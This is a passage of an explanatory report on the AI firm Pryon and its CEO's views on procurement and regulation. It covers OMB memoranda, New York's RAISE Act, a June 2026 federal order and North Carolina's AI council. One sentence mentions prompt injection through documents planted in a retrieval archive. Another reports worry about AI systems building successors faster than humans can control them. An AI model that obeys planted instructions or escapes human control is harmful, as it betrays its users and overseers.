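The institute calls the requirements interdependent, and Jablokov told Business North Carolina that Pryon has always tried to balance accuracy, security and speed. These requirements can conflict. A larger archive contains more near-duplicates, so the search is more likely to pick the wrong version of a rule. A second model that checks each citation improves accuracy but adds delay. On an isolated network, the agency can use only models that run on its own hardware, and new rules may reach the archive late. Access controls can hide the passage a user needs.

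Pryon ran into some of these problems in its first federal project, a chatbot called DTO Wingman for the Air Force's Digital Transformation Office. In Pryon's *Implementing Federal GenAI Solutions (Expert Q&A)*, the company's head of federal solutions admits that early versions were slow because each question passed through many connected systems. Their answers were also often correct but insufficient, which left users dissatisfied. Pryon says it has since fixed these problems. The account is candid for a marketing page, and it shows why accuracy has to include completeness. An answer such as "Above $25,000, with exceptions" may be correct but useless to someone who needs to know the exceptions.

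Government agencies have a demand for such tools. Air Force staff have to interpret and comply with more than 11,400 regulatory publications, according to *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Air Force Policy and Logistics Compliance* (Boicu and Sanghera, 2025). Carahsoft, Pryon's reseller, reports in *Pryon Solutions for the Public Sector* that the Air Force Research Lab has a Pryon-powered assistant called "Polly the Policy Bot". Pryon also describes work for the Internal Revenue Service, where support agents needed quick answers from tax policy documents. In *AI Use Cases Across Federal Government Agencies*, Pryon offers to help put together contract packages, so the invented procurement officer resembles the kind of customer it wants.

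FedScoop reports that Pryon's platform is certified at IL5, a Defense Department level for sensitive but unclassified information. This partly addresses a concern one congressman raised in April 2026 about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, but it doesn't remove every security risk. Pryon lists prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text hijack a model, among the dangers of consumer AI tools. A retrieval system is also vulnerable to it if an attacker gets a document into the archive.

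Pryon also has much larger competitors. The Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than a million users and offers models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military-Specific AI Tools Aim to Ease Admin Workload*. General models can do retrieval too, so Pryon has to show that its version is more accurate or easier to control, which its published figures don't do.

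### Buying AI

Jablokov has discussed procurement only in general terms. At the Aspen Security Forum he compared big technology companies, large defence contractors and consultancies, which can meet most of an agency's needs, to supermarkets, and smaller companies like his to specialist bakeries. "Buy from them, buy from them, buy from us," he said. He likened buying from several suppliers to having backup systems on an aircraft. He expects attackers to hit every one of these systems in a war, but thinks enough layers would keep the country defended.

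Relying on one supplier is a weakness, but Pryon also gains if agencies buy from small firms as well as big ones. More suppliers also mean more connections to secure and more archives to keep up to date. When asked to suggest policy changes, Jablokov named no law or purchasing rule. His fellow panellist, John Serafini of the satellite company HawkEye 360, asked for budgets passed on time, simpler arms sales to allies and looser limits on foreign investors.

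The rules agencies must follow come mainly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. On 3 April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and OMB wrote it to replace the Biden-era M-24-10. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. It replaced M-24-18, according to OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026).

M-25-21 sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must ensure human oversight of these systems, offer remedies or appeals to the people affected, and stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements. They must also test the systems before deploying them. Agencies publish a list of their AI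 uses at least once a year, along with the reasons for any waivers. Much of this matches what Jablokov wants, but a chatbot that answers questions about purchasing rules would probably not count as high-impact, so for many of Pryon's products, checking citations would be up to the agency.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) calls for AI that is effective, trustworthy and cost-effective. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds a preference for American products, purchasing based on performance, and contracts that avoid lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes too costly. According to FEDmanager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk*, agencies had 200 days to settle contract terms on government data and ownership, and 270 days to update their procedures. Both deadlines passed in 2025.

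The rule on lock-in fits Jablokov's advice to buy in layers, but fits his product less well. He told Krietzberg that the best AI companies build every part themselves, as Apple does with the iPhone. An agency that gets its index, access controls and citations from one company may find it hard to switch vendors. A contract that lets the agency export all three in a usable form could reduce that risk.

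A third memorandum, M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, covers large language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), as it is titled, requires agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones before extending those contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's guidance to contracting staff, *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), still referred to all three memoranda, and a limited search found no later OMB memorandum replacing them.

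Government Executive (2025) reports that one requirement is for models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". In the invented example, a system that found both thresholds and gave only the old one would arguably break this rule, even if it cited its source perfectly. A supplier might reply that the documents don't contradict each other, because the amendment replaced the manual. Either way, an answer that gives both figures with their dates would serve the officer best.

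M-26-04 does not ban any particular model and mostly requires suppliers to explain how they built, trained and modified their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. It also exempts national security systems that the Defense Department manages. The memorandum probably covers a public chatbot for Air Force regulations, but it would not cover many of the classified systems that Jablokov hopes to reach later.

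## Jablokov on regulation and the pace of AI

Jablokov thinks AI companies release their systems too carelessly, and that the largest of them will use regulation to keep competitors out. These views are consistent if the rules apply to companies that offer very capable models to millions of people and exempt smaller ones. New York's new AI law comes fairly close to this. A federal order from June 2026 has no exemption for small companies, but is unlikely to affect one like Pryon.

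### What he wants to slow down

In July 2023, Leaders described Jablokov as believing in "the need to slow down the deployment of AI" until there were principles and protections. The magazine's editors wrote that in their introduction. Jablokov doesn't use the phrase in the interview, though his answers are compatible with it. He complained that companies chasing market share had ignored decades of work on ethical guidelines, and said that AI without rules could expose intellectual property and spread misinformation. He wanted all AI developers to follow Pryon's example, but didn't say whether the government should make them.

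Deployment means putting a finished system into use, so even the editors' version would not restrict research. Jablokov made the same distinction in *President Biden’s AI Executive Order is an Imperfect but Needed First Step*, an undated interview on the business site MarketScale, probably from late 2023. He didn't mind researchers abandoning caution in a "microcosm" with universities and national laboratories. But he called it "wildly inappropriate" to sell access to a model worldwide and then apologise when criminals used it to break into medical records. He also rejected the argument that governments should regulate the applications and not the underlying model, comparing companies that make that argument to Pontius Pilate washing his hands.

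So the companies he wanted to slow down were the makers of large general models, and his reasons were false information, elections and cyberattacks, not extinction. He said in the same interview that experienced practitioners rolled their eyes at talk of AGI, but by 2025 he was predicting an AI that nobody could stop.

Some AI company employees worry about the stage before deployment. In July 2026, staff from rival companies signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they didn't ask any company to slow down yet, but were concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. Slower deployment wouldn't prevent that, because a company can use one model to build the next without releasing either.

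### The Biden order and the fear of a moat

Jablokov liked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI more than MarketScale's editors implied by calling it "imperfect" in their headline. He called the order "a solid attempt" and "pretty good scaffolding" for later rules, and was pleased that it set deadlines for agencies to work out how to regulate their own fields. He also noted its language on small businesses. When the interviewer asked where federal research money should go, he chose energy efficiency, including new chips, and security technology. He thought the market would take care of accuracy and scale.

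He then warned that the big companies wanted "enough regulation to keep out competition" but not so much that it restricted them, and said this was why they were on Capitol Hill so often. A few months earlier he had told Semafor that Hugh McColl, who built up Bank of America in the 1990s, said his bank stayed ahead of the regulators because it always paid more than they did. Jablokov expected the lobbyists of Meta and Google to "chisel themselves enough room", and to accept some guardrails because these would make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

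He was blunter at a conference in October 2023, where he said people were afraid of AI because "Big Tech are apex predators". He explained that monopolies leave customers with more advertising, worse products and higher prices (Confino, 2023, *The founder who sold the startup that would become Amazon’s Alexa*).

Wanting AI companies to be more careful is consistent with distrusting the rules they ask for. But a slowdown could protect the incumbents. If the government stopped new releases until it had agreed on principles, companies with products already on the market would keep their customers, while a newcomer would have to wait and keep paying its staff. To avoid this, Jablokov would need a rule that also restrained existing products or one that exempted newcomers, and he hasn't described either. Both of his views also suit Pryon, since limits on general chatbots would restrict its competitors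 and exemptions for small companies would help it directly.

### Does regulation protect incumbents?

The main argument that regulation burdens small companies more than large ones is about fixed costs. A safety law might require lawyers, tests and reports that cost $2 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 10% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 million, and 0.4% for one with sales of $500 million. The small company may have to forgo hiring engineers to pay for it, while the expense would have little effect on the large one.

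Differing state laws increase these costs. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Executive Order Carries Benefits for Providers, Users* notes that an AI provider has to write terms and disclosures that satisfy several states at once, work out which state's law applies to each user, and build its system accordingly. The trade association ACT (2026) argues that mandatory government review of models before release would especially harm startups and small businesses that build tools on those models. These companies wouldn't have to submit anything themselves, but they would have to wait for the models they depend on.

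Others make the accusation against particular companies. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, Eric Miller argues that Anthropic's warnings about AI would let its chief executive build a protective moat around the business. He may be right about who would benefit, but the warnings could still be true.

The record since 2023 supports Jablokov's view of lobbying better than his view of moats. More than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federally registered lobbyists, reported working on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. The advocacy group says the vast majority represented corporate interests and that they effectively stifled federal regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues also argue that corporate influence over AI regulation is pervasive. But if there was hardly any regulation, regulation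 can't be what kept newcomers out.

The need for money is a better explanation, and Jablokov also made this point when he told Semafor how much capital a company like his needs "just to turn our lights on day one". Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023, when Anthropic was a young company. Few startups can raise that much, whether or not there is a safety law.

His full claim is also hard to test because it fits whatever Congress does. Strict rules would count as the moat, and weak ones would count as the room that the lobbyists won. It is more useful to look at who has to comply with a particular law.

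### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models at a given time. The law defines them by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes two levels of duties:

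| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is | A company that has trained a frontier model or started to | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| What it publishes | A report on each new model, with its intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments |
| What it tells the state | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | The same, plus regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using its models internally |
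| What it pays the state | Nothing, unless it is fined | A share of the oversight office's costs |

Companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, have none of these duties, so most of the fixed-cost argument fails. The strictest rule also applies only to the incumbents. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of the law, bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share.

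Pryon almost certainly falls below both thresholds. Confino cites a valuation of about $410 million in 2023, lower than the range Axios reported. A company worth that much is very unlikely to have $500 million in annual sales. It would also struggle to train a frontier model. An Nvidia H100 chip does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, one training run would cost roughly $140 million. Pryon had raised $55 million by June 2023 and another $100 million that September, so a single run would have used nearly all the money it had raised. Newer chips lower the cost, but not enough to make such a run sensible for a document-search company.

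The bill text from the New York State Senate counts the revenue of affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a very large company would be a large developer. It also mentions fine-tuning and other material changes to an earlier model, so a company that heavily retrained someone else's frontier model might need legal advice on how the bill applies to it.

The revenue threshold weakens the law's safety protections, because a developer's sales are a poor guide to what its models can do and so to how dangerous they are. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but the amendment replaced this with revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A startup with billions from investors and few customers could now train an extremely capable model without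 ever having to publish a safety framework.

This is awkward for Jablokov, who predicts that AGI will come from a lonely person in a garage. If he is right, that person would be below both thresholds, and the exemptions that protect newcomers would also exempt the developer he has most reason to worry about from the law entirely.

New York's amendments copied much of California's law, so the two conflict less than critics might expect. But developers still have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and 15 days in California. The rules may also change again, since Davis Wright Tremaine expects both laws to be prime targets for a federal challenge.

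### The June 2026 federal order

Jablokov had expected work on AI regulation to continue under either party. President Trump rescinded Biden's order at the start of his second term, which counted against that prediction. But on 2 June 2026 he signed an order that Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the federal government's most far-reaching venture into the AI market so far. Biden had required some developers to notify the government before training and to share safety test results. Trump requested access to the models themselves but didn't require it.

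The process starts with a classified test of how good a model is at cyberattack and defence. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, and they help the government choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

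By its own terms, the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. It doesn't specify what happens to a company that declines to take part, and Arnold & Porter thinks agencies could use that gap to create incentives. Developers soon had a reason to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* calls the result a licensing system in practice.

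That description seems fair for the leading developers. If the government can take a model off the market, it is safer to ask first, regardless of the order's wording on licences. But these interventions hit two of the companies that regulation would protect if Jablokov is right. A discretionary system could still favour them later, because they can afford negotiators in Washington and a newcomer may not know whom to call.

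This order applies regardless of revenue, so it would cover a company of Pryon's size that built a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Nothing suggests that Pryon is building one. The order is more likely to affect Pryon indirectly. Pryon could get new models later than the chosen partners, and Arnold & Porter notes that voluntary standards may become requirements for companies that sell to the government.

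Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal AI bill and asked for comments, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development*. The request gave Jablokov an opportunity to present his views, but a limited search found no specific proposal from him to Congress, on this bill or any other.

### Advising North Carolina

Jablokov has an official role in his own state, on a council that can advise but can't pass laws. Governor Josh Stein created the North Carolina AI Leadership Council by executive order in September 2025, and the N.C. Department of Information Technology's *AI Leadership Council Members* lists Jablokov as a member.

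Jablokov attended the North Carolina AI Leadership Council's meeting on 5 November 2025, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2025). One theme of the group discussions was that competition and preventing monopolies would encourage responsible innovation. That sounds like something Jablokov would say, but the minutes don't record who raised it. He also attended the online meeting on 23 April 2026, where members discussed authoritative data sources for government AI and a right to appeal to a human. The council's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that meeting also attribute no remarks to him.

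Jablokov was absent on 9 June 2026, when the North Carolina AI Leadership Council adopted its plan by 16 votes to 1, according to its minutes. Hannah Drummond of the state's AFL-CIO labour federation cast the vote against. The governor's office published the plan on 1 July.

The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* contains 25 recommendations, mostly on training, public services and protecting residents. It expresses the same hope as Jablokov that AI will augment workers, but gives more weight to job losses than he has. It recommends that the state look for ways to discourage layoffs and record job losses caused by AI. Jablokov is a council member but missed the vote, so his membership alone doesn't show that he agrees with the roadmap.

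The plan also calls for new ways to evaluate AI products when state agencies buy them, and for an internal marketplace of approved tools. Pryon sells AI products, so Jablokov has a possible conflict of interest, as do council members from the software company SAS and from IBM. No evidence was found that the council's work has brought Pryon a contract.
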